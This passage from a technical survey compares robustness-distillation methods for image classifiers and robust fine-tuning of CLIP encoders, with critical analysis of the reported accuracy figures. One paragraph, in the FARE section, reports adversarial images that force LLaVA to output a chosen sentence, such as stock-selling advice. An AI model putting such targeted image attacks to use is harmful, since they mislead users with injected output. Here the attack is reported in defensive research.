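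SAAD helps most with the most harmful teachers and adds little with good ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, where even ARD beats TRADES by 6.57 points, SAAD improves on IGDM by only 0.90. With the Chen WRN-34-20, a good teacher on CIFAR-10, SAAD scored 52.69% and IGDM 52.55%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between seeds. Lee and Chung argue for using SAAD by default, since one rarely knows beforehand whether a teacher is good and the weights do no harm if it is.

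The improvement on CIFAR-10 also appears under Square Attack, which queries only the network's outputs and uses no gradients. The SAAD student of the Gowal teacher kept 58.61% accuracy, compared with 52.01% for IGDM. Both networks did worse under AutoAttack, so there is no sign that SAAD merely hides the gradient.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

SAAD's results in the table benefit from weight averaging, which reduces robust overfitting and is unrelated to entropy. From epoch 95, SAAD keeps a running average of the student's weights, and it uses the averaged network at the end. The other methods in the table don't use averaging. When Lee and Chung added averaging to every distillation method with the Gowal WRN-28-10 as teacher, IGDM rose from 44.76% to 48.18%, and SAAD's lead over IGDM shrank from 5.59 to 2.17 points. They did not repeat TRADES with averaging, so SAAD's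 lead over TRADES is probably overstated too.

The choice of checkpoint matters even more. With the Bartoldson teacher, the RSLAD student peaked at about 52.6% under PGD-20 before it overfitted. The SAAD student lost only 0.93 points after its best epoch and finished at 53.39%, so it peaked at about 54.3%. SAAD therefore led by six points at the end of training, but by less than two when each student is measured at its best epoch. Most of SAAD's benefit comes from preventing late overfitting, and early stopping achieves a good part of that without SAAD.

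Entropy weights also shrink the total loss. If a teacher puts 99% of its probability on one of ten classes and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is about 0.08, so the image's loss falls to 8% of its normal size. Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero, keeps its usual strength, so its relative effect grows. This extra regularisation could reduce overfitting even if it made no difference which images received more weight.

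One experiment is evidence against that explanation. Lee and Chung replaced the entropy on the attacked image with the entropy on the clean one, which should also be very low for a confident teacher. With the Gowal teacher, this gave 47.85% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the 48.18% from unweighted IGDM with averaging, and clean accuracy fell to 80.78%. Measuring the teacher's uncertainty under attack therefore seems to matter. Giving every image the same small weight would be a cleaner control.

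The sample weights can be added to other methods. With the Gowal teacher, they raised ARD's accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack from 42.22% to 50.39% and lowered its clean accuracy from 84.39% to 81.95%. If the weighted run also used averaging, as SAAD does, it should be compared with ARD plus averaging, which scored 47.68%. The gain would then be 2.7 points, similar to the gain over IGDM.

Adding the weights to ARD or RSLAD takes one more teacher forward pass per batch, although Lee and Chung say it adds no computation. Both methods run the teacher only on clean images, and the weights need its entropy on the attacked ones. The extra pass still takes much less computation than SAAD's full attack. Someone who has to use a confident teacher should probably start with RSLAD, early stopping and weight averaging, and then add the entropy weights.

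### SAAD-C: using the down-weighted images for clean accuracy

SAAD nearly ignores images on which the teacher is certain, although the teacher's answers there are usually right. SAAD-C puts them to use in a clean loss:

SAAD loss + β · (1 − w / log C) · KL(T(x) || S(x))

Dividing the entropy by its maximum, log C, gives a number between 0 and 1. An image with a low weight in the adversarial loss therefore has a high weight in the clean loss. RSLAD also has a clean loss, but weights it equally for every image.

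The constant β needs care. Lee and Chung varied it for a ResNet-18 student of the Gowal WRN-28-10.

| β | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SAAD) | 83.69% | 50.35% |
| 0.1 | 85.49% | 50.14% |
| 0.2 | 86.39% | 49.72% |
| 0.25 | 87.93% | 47.02% |
| 0.3 | 88.13% | 42.65% |
| 0.5 | 88.19% | 40.78% |

Up to 0.2, clean accuracy rises by 2.7 points and robust accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, which is a good trade. Between 0.2 and 0.3, robust accuracy drops by seven points, and at 0.5 the student is no more robust than one produced by plain adversarial training.

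The weights make the drop less surprising. For the teacher that puts 99% on one class, the adversarial loss has a weight of about 0.08. At β = 0.2 the clean loss already has a weight of 0.19, so a small further increase in β lets it dominate. The safe range of β must then depend on the teacher's confidence. Lee and Chung used 0.2 for both of their CIFAR-10 teachers and 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where it lowered robust accuracy by 0.37 and 0.73 points respectively. With a new teacher, it is safer to start near 0.1 and raise β slowly.

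When Lee and Chung added a uniform clean term to SAAD and varied its strength, it reduced robust accuracy more for the same gain in clean accuracy.

### PeerAiD: training a teacher for this student

Instead of giving an unreliable teacher less weight, one can train a teacher on the student's own attacks. PeerAiD starts a second network, the peer, from random weights and trains it at the same time as the student. The attack looks for the input on which the student differs most from the peer's clean prediction, KL(P(x) || S(x′)), where P is the peer. Both networks then learn from the same attacked image. The peer learns its correct label and, to a varying degree, the student's prediction. The student's loss is

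λ₁ · CE(y, S(x′)) + λ₂ · τ² · KL(P(x′) || S(x′)) + λ₃ · τ² · KL(S(x) || S(x′))

where τ is the temperature. It combines the hard label, the peer's soft label and the TRADES term.

The peer soon classifies adversarial images made against the student much more accurately than a pretrained robust teacher of the same architecture does, yet its accuracy is almost 0% on attacks against itself. Jung and colleagues conclude that a useful teacher need not be robust, as long as it correctly classifies attacks on this student. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that good teachers share the student's weaknesses. The peer is right on most attacks against the student but almost none against itself, so few images should count as transferable, yet the student still does well.

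How the peer helps is less clear. For CIFAR-10, the supplementary material of *PeerAiD* lists λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0 and λ₃ = 1. With these values, the student never learns from the peer's soft labels, and the peer affects the student only through the attack. The printed values of λ₁ and λ₂ may be swapped, so implementers should follow the code.

The reported gains did not hold up in a later comparison. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10.

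| Experiment | IAD | RSLAD | AdaAD | PeerAiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, ResNet-18 teacher | 49.88% | 51.03% | 50.08% | 52.57% |
| *CARD*, WRN-28-10 teacher | 49.22% | 51.90% | 51.90% | 49.56% |
| *CARD*, WRN-34-10 teacher | 50.10% | 51.49% | 52.02% | 50.25% |

In the original experiments, only PeerAiD used weight averaging, and the other three methods had a TRADES-trained teacher no larger than the student. In *CARD*, the other methods had a large robust teacher, which raised AdaAD's score by almost two points. PeerAiD scored two to three points lower than in its original paper. Their larger teacher cannot explain that drop, which more likely comes from a difference in training details, possibly the averaging. PeerAiD did better on CIFAR-100, where it nearly matched RSLAD (27.97% against 28.00%).

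PeerAiD looks most useful when no robust teacher exists, because it needs no pretraining. In Jung and colleagues' tests, its student had 85.01% clean accuracy, four percentage points more than RSLAD's.

### CARD: correcting the teacher with the student

A large pretrained teacher can also be adjusted to its student instead of being replaced. *CARD* (cyclic adversarial robustness distillation) does this in three stages:

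1. Distil a student in the usual way, with AdaAD or with AdaAD and IGDM.
2. Freeze the student and train the teacher on the student's predictions for 20 epochs.
3. Freeze the teacher and continue training the same student for 30 epochs.

Learning from a weaker network could make the teacher worse, so the second stage first tries to improve the student's predictions. It changes each image within the usual limit to lower the student's loss on the correct class, whereas an attack would raise it. The student's prediction on this easier image becomes the teacher's target for the clean image. For a second loss, an attack on the teacher searches for the input where its prediction differs most from the student's prediction on the clean image. The teacher is then trained to match that student prediction on the input found.

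A theorem gives a condition under which this is safe. Let m be the student's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class. If m is positive and the divergence from the student's prediction to the teacher's is below m²/2, the teacher also picks the correct class. For a student prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), where the first class is correct, m is 0.5 and the limit is 0.125. For (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the limit is only 0.00125, so the teacher's prediction would have to match the student's almost exactly. The theorem doesn't apply when the student is wrong, because m is then not positive.

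One cycle raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by 0.03 to 0.85 points and 0.4 on average. A second cycle added almost nothing. The consistency is encouraging, but the student also trains for 30 more epochs than the one it is compared with, which could account for part of the small gain. The CIFAR-10 teachers had 53.77% and 54.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, so these results don't show whether the same feedback would make a very strong, overconfident teacher more useful.

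## Using several teachers to balance clean and robust accuracy

Distillation from a robust teacher leaves the student about ten points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) reports that a ResNet-18 reached 94.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 83.99% with RSLAD. The robust teacher, a TRADES WRN-34-10, classified only 84.91% of clean images correctly, so the student was unlikely to do much better by learning from it. To raise clean accuracy, the paper adds a second teacher for the clean images, an ordinary network trained without attacks.

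The student inherits some of the deficit, but other evidence suggests that this is not the main cause. The Bartoldson WRN-94-16 has 93.68% clean accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-56 that Zhao and colleagues added (93.18%). But when Lee and Chung distilled the WRN-94-16 into a ResNet-18 with six existing methods, the students' clean accuracy was only 84.3% to 85.1%. Training on attacked images probably uses capacity that a small network needs for clean ones. An ordinary teacher may therefore help mainly by changing the loss on clean images rather than by making fewer mistakes.

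### One teacher for each kind of input

Zhao and colleagues presented their first version, MTARD (multi-teacher adversarial robustness distillation), at the ECCV conference in 2022. B-MTARD, the "balanced" version of 2023, uses the same loss:

loss = w_c · KL(C(x) || S(x)) + w_r · KL(R(x′) || S(x′))

C is the ordinary ("clean") teacher, R is the robust teacher, and the weights w_c and w_r add up to 1. The attack maximises the student's cross-entropy with the hard label, as in ARD. Both teachers stay frozen.

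Each teacher labels only the inputs it handles well. The ordinary ResNet-56 has 0% accuracy under PGD-20, so its labels for attacked images would help little.

### Why the targets conflict

The clean and attacked images differ by at most 8/255 in any colour value, but the student is trained to match a different teacher on each. Suppose the ordinary teacher predicts (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) on the clean image and the robust teacher predicts (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) on the attacked one. The logit for class 1 then exceeds the logit for class 2 by log(0.98/0.015) = 4.18 on the clean image, while the two are equal on the attacked image.

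A student that matches both targets must lose a margin of 4.18 over a tiny distance. Somewhere between the two images, the average slope of its margin across the 3,072 colour values must be at least

4.18 / (8/255) / 3,072 ≈ 0.043

In the earlier example of a student distilled on clean images, a slope of 0.03 let an attacker flip the label. The table compares this case with two ways of using only the robust teacher, which predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image.

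| Source of labels | Margin on clean image | Margin on attacked image | Slope needed to match both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher on x, robust teacher on x′ | 4.18 | 0 | 0.043 |
| Robust teacher on each image | 1.25 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Robust teacher's clean prediction for both (RSLAD) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

In practice the student ends up somewhere between the targets, and the loss weights determine where.

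The teachers may also predict different classes. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary teacher has 76.65% clean accuracy and the robust one 60.96%, so they must disagree on at least 15.69% of the clean test images. They probably disagree less often on the images they were both trained on.

### Balancing the teachers' entropies

B-MTARD reduces this conflict by adjusting the teachers' temperatures. Zhao and colleagues start from what they call a teacher's "knowledge scale", the divergence of its prediction from a uniform one. With N classes, this is

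KL(T || uniform) = log N − H(T)

where H is the predictive entropy. The name is generous, because a teacher that is certain and wrong scores as highly as one that is certain and right. The quantity only measures confidence.

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary teacher scored 2.25 out of a possible 2.30, and the robust teacher scored 1.34. Their average entropies were therefore about 0.05 and 0.96, which makes the ordinary teacher's soft labels nearly hard. After each batch, B-MTARD updates the two temperatures:

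τ_c ← τ_c − 0.001 · sign(H_c − H_r)

τ_r ← τ_r − 0.001 · sign(H_r − H_c)

H_c is the ordinary teacher's entropy on the clean images, and H_r is the robust teacher's entropy on the attacked ones. These rules soften the more certain teacher's predictions and sharpen the other's until their entropies are equal. The teachers' temperatures must stay between 1 and 10, and the student's temperature is always 1.

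Both temperatures normally start at 1, which is also the lower limit. The robust teacher's predictions are the less certain ones, and its temperature can't be lowered to sharpen them, so B-MTARD in effect only softens the ordinary teacher's predictions. By the last epoch, the two teachers' entropies were about 1.05 and 0.98, and the robust teacher's had hardly changed.

In the example, a temperature of 4 turns the ordinary teacher's prediction into (0.618, 0.217, 0.165). This prediction has an entropy of 0.93, close to the robust teacher's 0.95 on the attacked image. The margin on the clean image falls from 4.18 to 1.04, and the slope needed to match both targets falls from 0.043 to 0.011.

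Softening the robust teacher's labels as well made the student less robust. When both temperatures started at 5, the student's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 51.68% to 47.89%, while its clean accuracy rose from 88.20% to 89.27%. This robust teacher was already fairly uncertain, so the result does not show how a higher temperature would affect an overconfident one.

### Balancing the student's learning speeds

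MTARD and B-MTARD also adjust the loss weights, because the student learns clean images faster than attacked ones. They divide each loss by its value on the first batch:

L̃_c = L_c(t) / L_c(0) and L̃_r = L_r(t) / L_r(0)

A ratio of 0.2 means that 20% of the original loss remains. The target for the clean weight is

g_c = L̃_c^β / (L̃_c^β + L̃_r^β)

and the target for the robust weight is g_r = 1 − g_c. The actual weights move slowly towards these targets:

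w ← 0.025 · g + 0.975 · w

If the clean loss has fallen to 0.2 of its starting value and the attacked loss to 0.6, then with β = 1 the target weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the attacked images gradually get three times the weight of the clean ones. Each weight is roughly an average over the last 40 batches, so one unusual batch has little effect.

The starting losses are a weak point because they come from a single batch, and B-MTARD records them before it softens the ordinary teacher's labels. Softer labels can shrink the clean loss even if the student has learned nothing, and the rule would then shift weight to the attacked images as if the student had improved.

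Zhao and colleagues' ablation suggests that the temperatures matter more than the weights. Adding the weight rule to entropy balancing raised the average of clean and robust accuracy by only 0.15 to 0.33 points, depending on the attack, while adding entropy balancing to the weight rule raised it by 0.82 to 0.94 points.

### Results for MTARD and B-MTARD

The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack (AA). RSLAD used the same robust teachers but no ordinary teacher. The Tiny-ImageNet student in the fifth row is a PreActResNet-18.

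| Student and dataset | RSLAD clean | RSLAD AA | MTARD clean | MTARD AA | B-MTARD clean | B-MTARD AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.99% | 50.98% | 87.36% | 46.18% | 88.20% | 47.44% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 83.20% | 50.23% | 89.26% | 41.02% | 89.09% | 44.58% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 58.25% | 26.50% | 64.30% | 21.31% | 65.08% | 23.98% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 59.01% | 26.33% | 67.01% | 21.61% | 66.13% | 24.01% |
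| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 48.78% | 17.11% | 52.98% | 16.84% | 56.81% | 17.71% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 45.69% | 17.09% | 50.50% | 15.06% | 52.98% | 15.68% |

Adding the second teacher usually raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. In five of the six cases, B-MTARD gained 4.2 to 8.0 points of clean accuracy over RSLAD and lost 1.4 to 5.7 points of robust accuracy. The exception is the PreActResNet-18, which improved on both, but ARD's student was more robust (53.22% clean, 19.91% under AutoAttack). *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) likewise describes MTARD as high in clean accuracy but "seldom the most robust".

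Entropy balancing seems to improve on MTARD. B-MTARD was more robust than MTARD in all six cases, by 0.6 to 3.6 points, and had higher clean accuracy in four. This fits the evidence that overconfident labels harm small students. A fixed temperature of about 4 for the ordinary teacher might work just as well, but Zhao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Better teachers again did not improve the student. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-56 teacher with a WRN-34-10 that had 95.83% clean accuracy lowered the student's average of clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20 from 69.94% to 69.09%. Using a larger robust teacher as well lowered it to 68.49%.

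### What an averaged score hides

Zhao and colleagues rank methods and choose the best checkpoint by "weighted robust accuracy", the plain average of clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack, B-MTARD's MobileNetV2 scores 66.84% and RSLAD's scores 66.72%. B-MTARD's higher score comes entirely from clean accuracy. Its student correctly classifies 589 more of the 10,000 test images than RSLAD's when there is no attack, but 565 fewer under attack.

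The average equals the accuracy one would see if an attacker tampered with exactly half of all inputs. For any other share q, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

With the MobileNetV2 figures, RSLAD scores highest when q, the share of inputs attacked, is above 51%, and B-MTARD scores highest between 9% and 51%. Below 9%, the highest score goes to an ordinary network with 93.35% clean accuracy and no robustness. Someone who expects attacks on only 5% of inputs would therefore choose the undefended network, which is rarely what they want, because those few attacks may be the ones that do damage. Clean and robust accuracy should be kept separate unless there is good reason to believe in a particular q.

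The averaged score also depends heavily on the attack. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, B-MTARD leads RSLAD by 2.61 points under FGSM but by only 0.33 points under AutoAttack. Under FGSM, B-MTARD even appears more robust than RSLAD (61.42% against 60.41%). A weak attack leaves many images easy to classify, so high clean accuracy helps a student in both halves of the average.

Zou and colleagues report a larger change. The version of DARD that also trains on clean images scored 84.22% against a targeted form of PGD, 1.9 points above standard DARD, and 64.23% against AutoAttack, 1.4 points below standard DARD.

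### CIARD and later two-teacher designs

*CIARD* (2025), short for cyclic iterative adversarial robustness distillation, keeps the two teachers and makes three changes:

1. The attack maximises the divergence between the student and the ordinary teacher on the perturbed image.
2. A "push loss" moves the student's prediction on the attacked image away from the ordinary teacher's, but only on images that this teacher misclassifies.
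3. After epoch 50 of 300, the robust teacher also trains on the attacked images with their hard labels, at a very low learning rate.

The push loss directly addresses the conflict between teachers by discouraging the student from copying the ordinary teacher's errors under attack. The new attack is harder to justify, because an ordinary network is much easier to fool than a robust student. The attack may therefore increase the divergence most quickly by changing the teacher's prediction and leaving the student's almost untouched. The student would then train on fairly weak attacks.

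*CIARD* also reports that the ordinary teacher's robust accuracy rose during training, and attributes this to the push loss. But that teacher is frozen, so the rise can only come from changes in the attacked images, which presumably became less effective against it.

The gains over B-MTARD are small. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20.

| Student and dataset | B-MTARD clean | B-MTARD PGD-20 | CIARD clean | CIARD PGD-20 |
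|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.20% | 51.68% | 88.87% | 51.70% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 89.09% | 47.56% | 89.51% | 47.67% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 65.08% | 28.50% | 65.73% | 28.05% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 66.13% | 28.47% | 66.72% | 27.02% |

Clean accuracy rose by about half a point everywhere, while robust accuracy stayed the same on CIFAR-10 and fell on CIFAR-100. The average improvements in the abstract, 3.53% in defence rates and 5.87% in clean accuracy, must therefore include comparisons with weaker methods. The B-MTARD figures match those Zhao and colleagues had published, and CIARD was trained with a different learning-rate schedule and smaller batches, which could explain the half-point gain in clean accuracy. The listed test attacks do not include AutoAttack.

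In CIARD's ablation on ResNet-18, retraining the robust teacher raised clean accuracy from 87.76% to 88.63% and barely changed robustness. Adding the push loss then raised robust accuracy by 0.51 points under the TRADES version of PGD-20. Retraining on hard labels could in principle make the robust teacher overconfident, although the low learning rate limits this risk.

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) combines feature matching with two teachers, one robust and one ordinary. In one variant, the student gets soft labels from both teachers but matches only the robust teacher's internal features. The other variant also matches the ordinary teacher's features and learns separate attention weights for each teacher that set how strongly each pair of layers is matched. Matching an ordinary network's features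 might bring in the brittle patterns that attackers exploit, so the first variant seems safer.

### Using only an ordinary teacher

Training a robust teacher takes a lot of compute, and some methods use only an ordinary one. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020) trains a robust network so that its logits on attacked images match an ordinary network's logits on the clean versions. The basic version keeps the ordinary network fixed, while the "learnable" version trains both networks together so that the ordinary one can move towards a decision boundary the robust one can follow. The robust network has no hard-label loss term of its own.

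Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, combine a fixed ordinary teacher with the self-matching term of TRADES. With z for the student's logits, v for the teacher's and MSE for the mean squared error, their loss is

β · [MSE(z(x), v(x)) + MSE(z(x′), v(x))] + MSE(z(x), z(x′))

The clean and attacked images share one target, v(x), so the student can match it on both without changing its output between them. The last term also keeps the student's predictions on the two images close. This term, or its large weight, is probably why the method works, since RSLAD with labels from a non-robust teacher alone did worse than plain adversarial training.

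The teacher here is another ResNet-18, so its training adds little to the total cost. All figures below are averages over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.96% | 47.17% | 56.41% | 22.49% |
| TRADES | 84.09% | 50.26% | 57.23% | 23.83% |
| Helper-based adversarial training | 85.45% | 49.68% | 58.39% | 23.78% |
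| Al-Najjar and colleagues, β = 0.2 | 86.33% | 50.56% | 62.25% | 24.20% |

Helper-based adversarial training, by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, also uses an ordinary teacher but keeps the hard labels. It aims to reduce the excessive margins that adversarial training creates. In this comparison it gained clean accuracy but lost a little robustness, while the method without hard labels improved on TRADES in both. The five-point gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is the most impressive result, because robust accuracy did not fall.

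### Does a second teacher beat a different loss weight?

Any method with separate loss terms for clean and robust accuracy can trade one for the other by changing the terms' weights. A second teacher is worthwhile only if it gives more robustness at the same clean accuracy. Showing this requires plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy for each method as the weights vary. Zhao and colleagues compare methods only at single settings, as does *CIARD*, so the best available check is to compare results from different experiments.

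B-MTARD clearly works better than lowering β in TRADES. In the original TRADES experiments, a ResNet-18 trained with β = 1 reached 87.01% clean accuracy and 44.68% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. B-MTARD reached 88.20% and 51.68%. The gap seems too large to come from the training schedule alone.

Changing how RSLAD weights clean and attacked images is probably not enough to match B-MTARD's clean accuracy, at least with the TRADES WRN-34-10 as teacher, so the clean images need labels from another source. If the attacked images get no weight, RSLAD becomes distillation on clean images. A MobileNetV2 distilled that way from such a teacher had only 85.6% clean accuracy, compared with 89.09% for B-MTARD's MobileNetV2.

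Those labels can be used without labels from a robust teacher. The table compares ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. Its last column gives the TRADES result from the same experiments to show how much the training recipes differ.

| Method | Teacher | Clean | AA | TRADES clean / AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Najjar and colleagues, β = 0.2 | Ordinary | 86.33% | 50.56% | 84.09% / 50.26% |
| Al-Najjar and colleagues, β = 0.3 | Ordinary | 86.92% | 49.84% | 84.09% / 50.26% |
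| Al-Najjar and colleagues, β = 0.4 | Ordinary | 87.71% | 48.97% | 84.09% / 50.26% |
| MTARD | Both | 87.36% | 46.18% | 83.00% / 49.03% |
| B-MTARD | Both | 88.20% | 47.44% | 83.00% / 49.03% |

With β = 0.4, the single ordinary teacher beat MTARD in both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with that teacher, B-MTARD was half a point better on clean images and 1.5 points worse under AutoAttack. Extending the single-teacher curve to B-MTARD's clean accuracy of 88.20% would put it about one point above B-MTARD in robustness, but the TRADES baselines differ by about as much, so the two methods are roughly level. SAAD-C, which uses a single robust teacher, also came close to B-MTARD at one setting, with 87.93% clean and 47.02% robust accuracy.

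On CIFAR-100 the second teacher may help. At β = 0.4, the single ordinary teacher gave 65.12% clean accuracy and 23.32% under AutoAttack. B-MTARD gave 65.08% and 23.98%, even though TRADES did slightly worse in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The benefit would be about one point of robustness, and it requires training or finding a WRN-70-16.

A fairer test would keep the robust teacher, replace the ordinary one with smoothed hard labels of the same entropy, and vary the clean weight in both versions. The ordinary teacher's labels are nearly hard before softening, so smoothed labels might work just as well. Until someone runs that test, Al-Najjar and colleagues' method is the more sensible first choice for anyone who wants higher clean accuracy but has no robust teacher. Someone who already has a robust teacher can add an ordinary one with little extra computation, but should soften its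 labels and report AutoAttack accuracy separately.

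## Distilling from large pretrained and vision-language models

The teachers discussed so far all had a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can sort photographs into any classes a user describes in words, because it learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. LLaVA and other systems that answer questions about images use CLIP's image encoder as their first stage. CLIP has broad knowledge to pass on to a student, but almost no resistance to small adversarial perturbations.

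### What changes when the teacher is CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and training pulled the embeddings of matching images and captions together. To classify an image x, one writes a prompt tₖ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

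fₖ(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

"Zero-shot" classification means doing this on a dataset that the model was not trained for.

The similarities act as logits, but they all lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax needs a very low temperature. At a temperature of 1, similarities of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.25 give nearly equal probabilities. At a temperature of 0.01, they give probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. Some papers leave this temperature out of their printed losses, but their code presumably includes it, because without it the correct class could never get a probability above 1% when there are 1,000 classes.

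A soft label from CLIP also depends on the set of class prompts. Training the student to match the teacher's image embedding avoids this, because the embedding does not depend on the classes.

The largest CLIP image encoder in these experiments is ViT-L/14, a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters and 14-pixel-wide image patches. Its robustness to changed data does not extend to worst-case perturbations. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that it correctly classified 87.9% of ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, but 0.0% once an attacker could change each colour value by up to 2/255.

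Perturbation limits are smaller for these models than the 8/255 used on CIFAR, but the attacker can change 49 times as many colour values, because a typical CLIP input has 150,528. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains at the two usual settings, 1/255 with two attack steps and 2/255 with ten. Robust accuracies from the two settings are not comparable.

### TeCoA and FARE

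The first robust CLIP came from ordinary adversarial training. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA), which fine-tunes the image encoder with the loss

TeCoA loss = CE(y, softmax(f(x′)/τ))

where τ is CLIP's temperature and x′ is the attacked image. The embeddings of the class prompts stay fixed and take the place of a classifier's last layer. Robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

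Schlarmann and colleagues point out two drawbacks of TeCoA. It uses only the prompts for ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the similarity between images and all other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embedding. LLaVA uses the embedding without normalizing it, so a change in length can damage its answers.

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text:

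FARE loss = max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ₀ is the frozen original image encoder, and φ is the copy being trained. This is close to ARD but uses an embedding distance instead of the KL divergence.

| | ARD | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Teacher's probabilities for the clean image | Original encoder's embedding of the clean image |
| Distance | KL divergence | Squared Euclidean distance |
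| Teacher | A separate network, normally robust | The student's own starting weights, not robust |
| Attack maximises | Cross-entropy with the hard label | The training loss itself |

The last row makes FARE more like RSLAD, whose attack and outer loss also share one divergence and need no labels.

The teacher does not need to be robust because it only processes clean images, on which its embeddings are reliable. The student's robustness comes from the attacks used in training. FARE also needs no separate loss on clean images, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged, which makes the maximum distance at least as large as the distance on the clean image. Lowering the maximum therefore also limits the clean distance.

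Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/‖φ₀(x)‖. This bound justifies the choice of loss but guarantees little in practice. If the top two classes differ by 0.05 in similarity, the bound guarantees that the prediction stays the same only while the embedding moves by less than 1.25% of its length.

Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The table uses the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its zero-shot columns show averages over 13 datasets.

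| Encoder (training limit) | ImageNet, clean | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's advantage over TeCoA is in clean accuracy, which is about seven points higher at both training limits. Its half-point lead in the bottom right corner comes from one dataset, PCAM, which has two classes of tissue image. Both encoders score 50% on PCAM without an attack, no better than guessing, and excluding PCAM they are level at about 31%. TeCoA is clearly more robust on ImageNet (44.3% against 33.3% at 4/255), as expected, since it trains on ImageNet's labels.

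FARE is most useful inside larger systems, because the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA with images meant to make it output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 trials with the original encoder and in none with the encoder trained with FARE at that limit. Without attacks, LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks was 76.2 with the original encoder, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA.

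### Softer targets from the original CLIP

The original CLIP can also supply soft labels. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (PMG-AFT, 2024) adds constraints from the original model to adversarial fine-tuning. *AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) drops the hard labels altogether. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the original CLIP's prediction for the clean image and the student's prediction for the attacked one, which gives the same gradients as ARD's KL term.

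Cui and colleagues also soften the target. They divide the original CLIP's similarities by a higher temperature, τ/γ, with γ between 0 and 1, while the student keeps τ. For the similarities 0.30, 0.26 and 0.25, γ = 0.5 changes the target from (0.976, 0.018, 0.007) to (0.821, 0.111, 0.067). They argue that the original prediction contains useful information about how classes relate, but that its confidence suits clean images and not a robust model.

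The table averages 15 datasets, including ImageNet, and uses PGD-20 with a limit of 1/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.20% | 6.24% |
| TeCoA | 56.93% | 38.51% |
| PMG-AFT | 59.23% | 41.66% |
| AGFT | 61.35% | 46.57% |

AGFT improves on TeCoA by eight points in robustness and four in clean accuracy. TeCoA uses hard labels, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using soft labels and how much from softening them further. The results table also omits FARE, the closest competing method, which takes its targets from the same model.

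### Distilling into smaller networks

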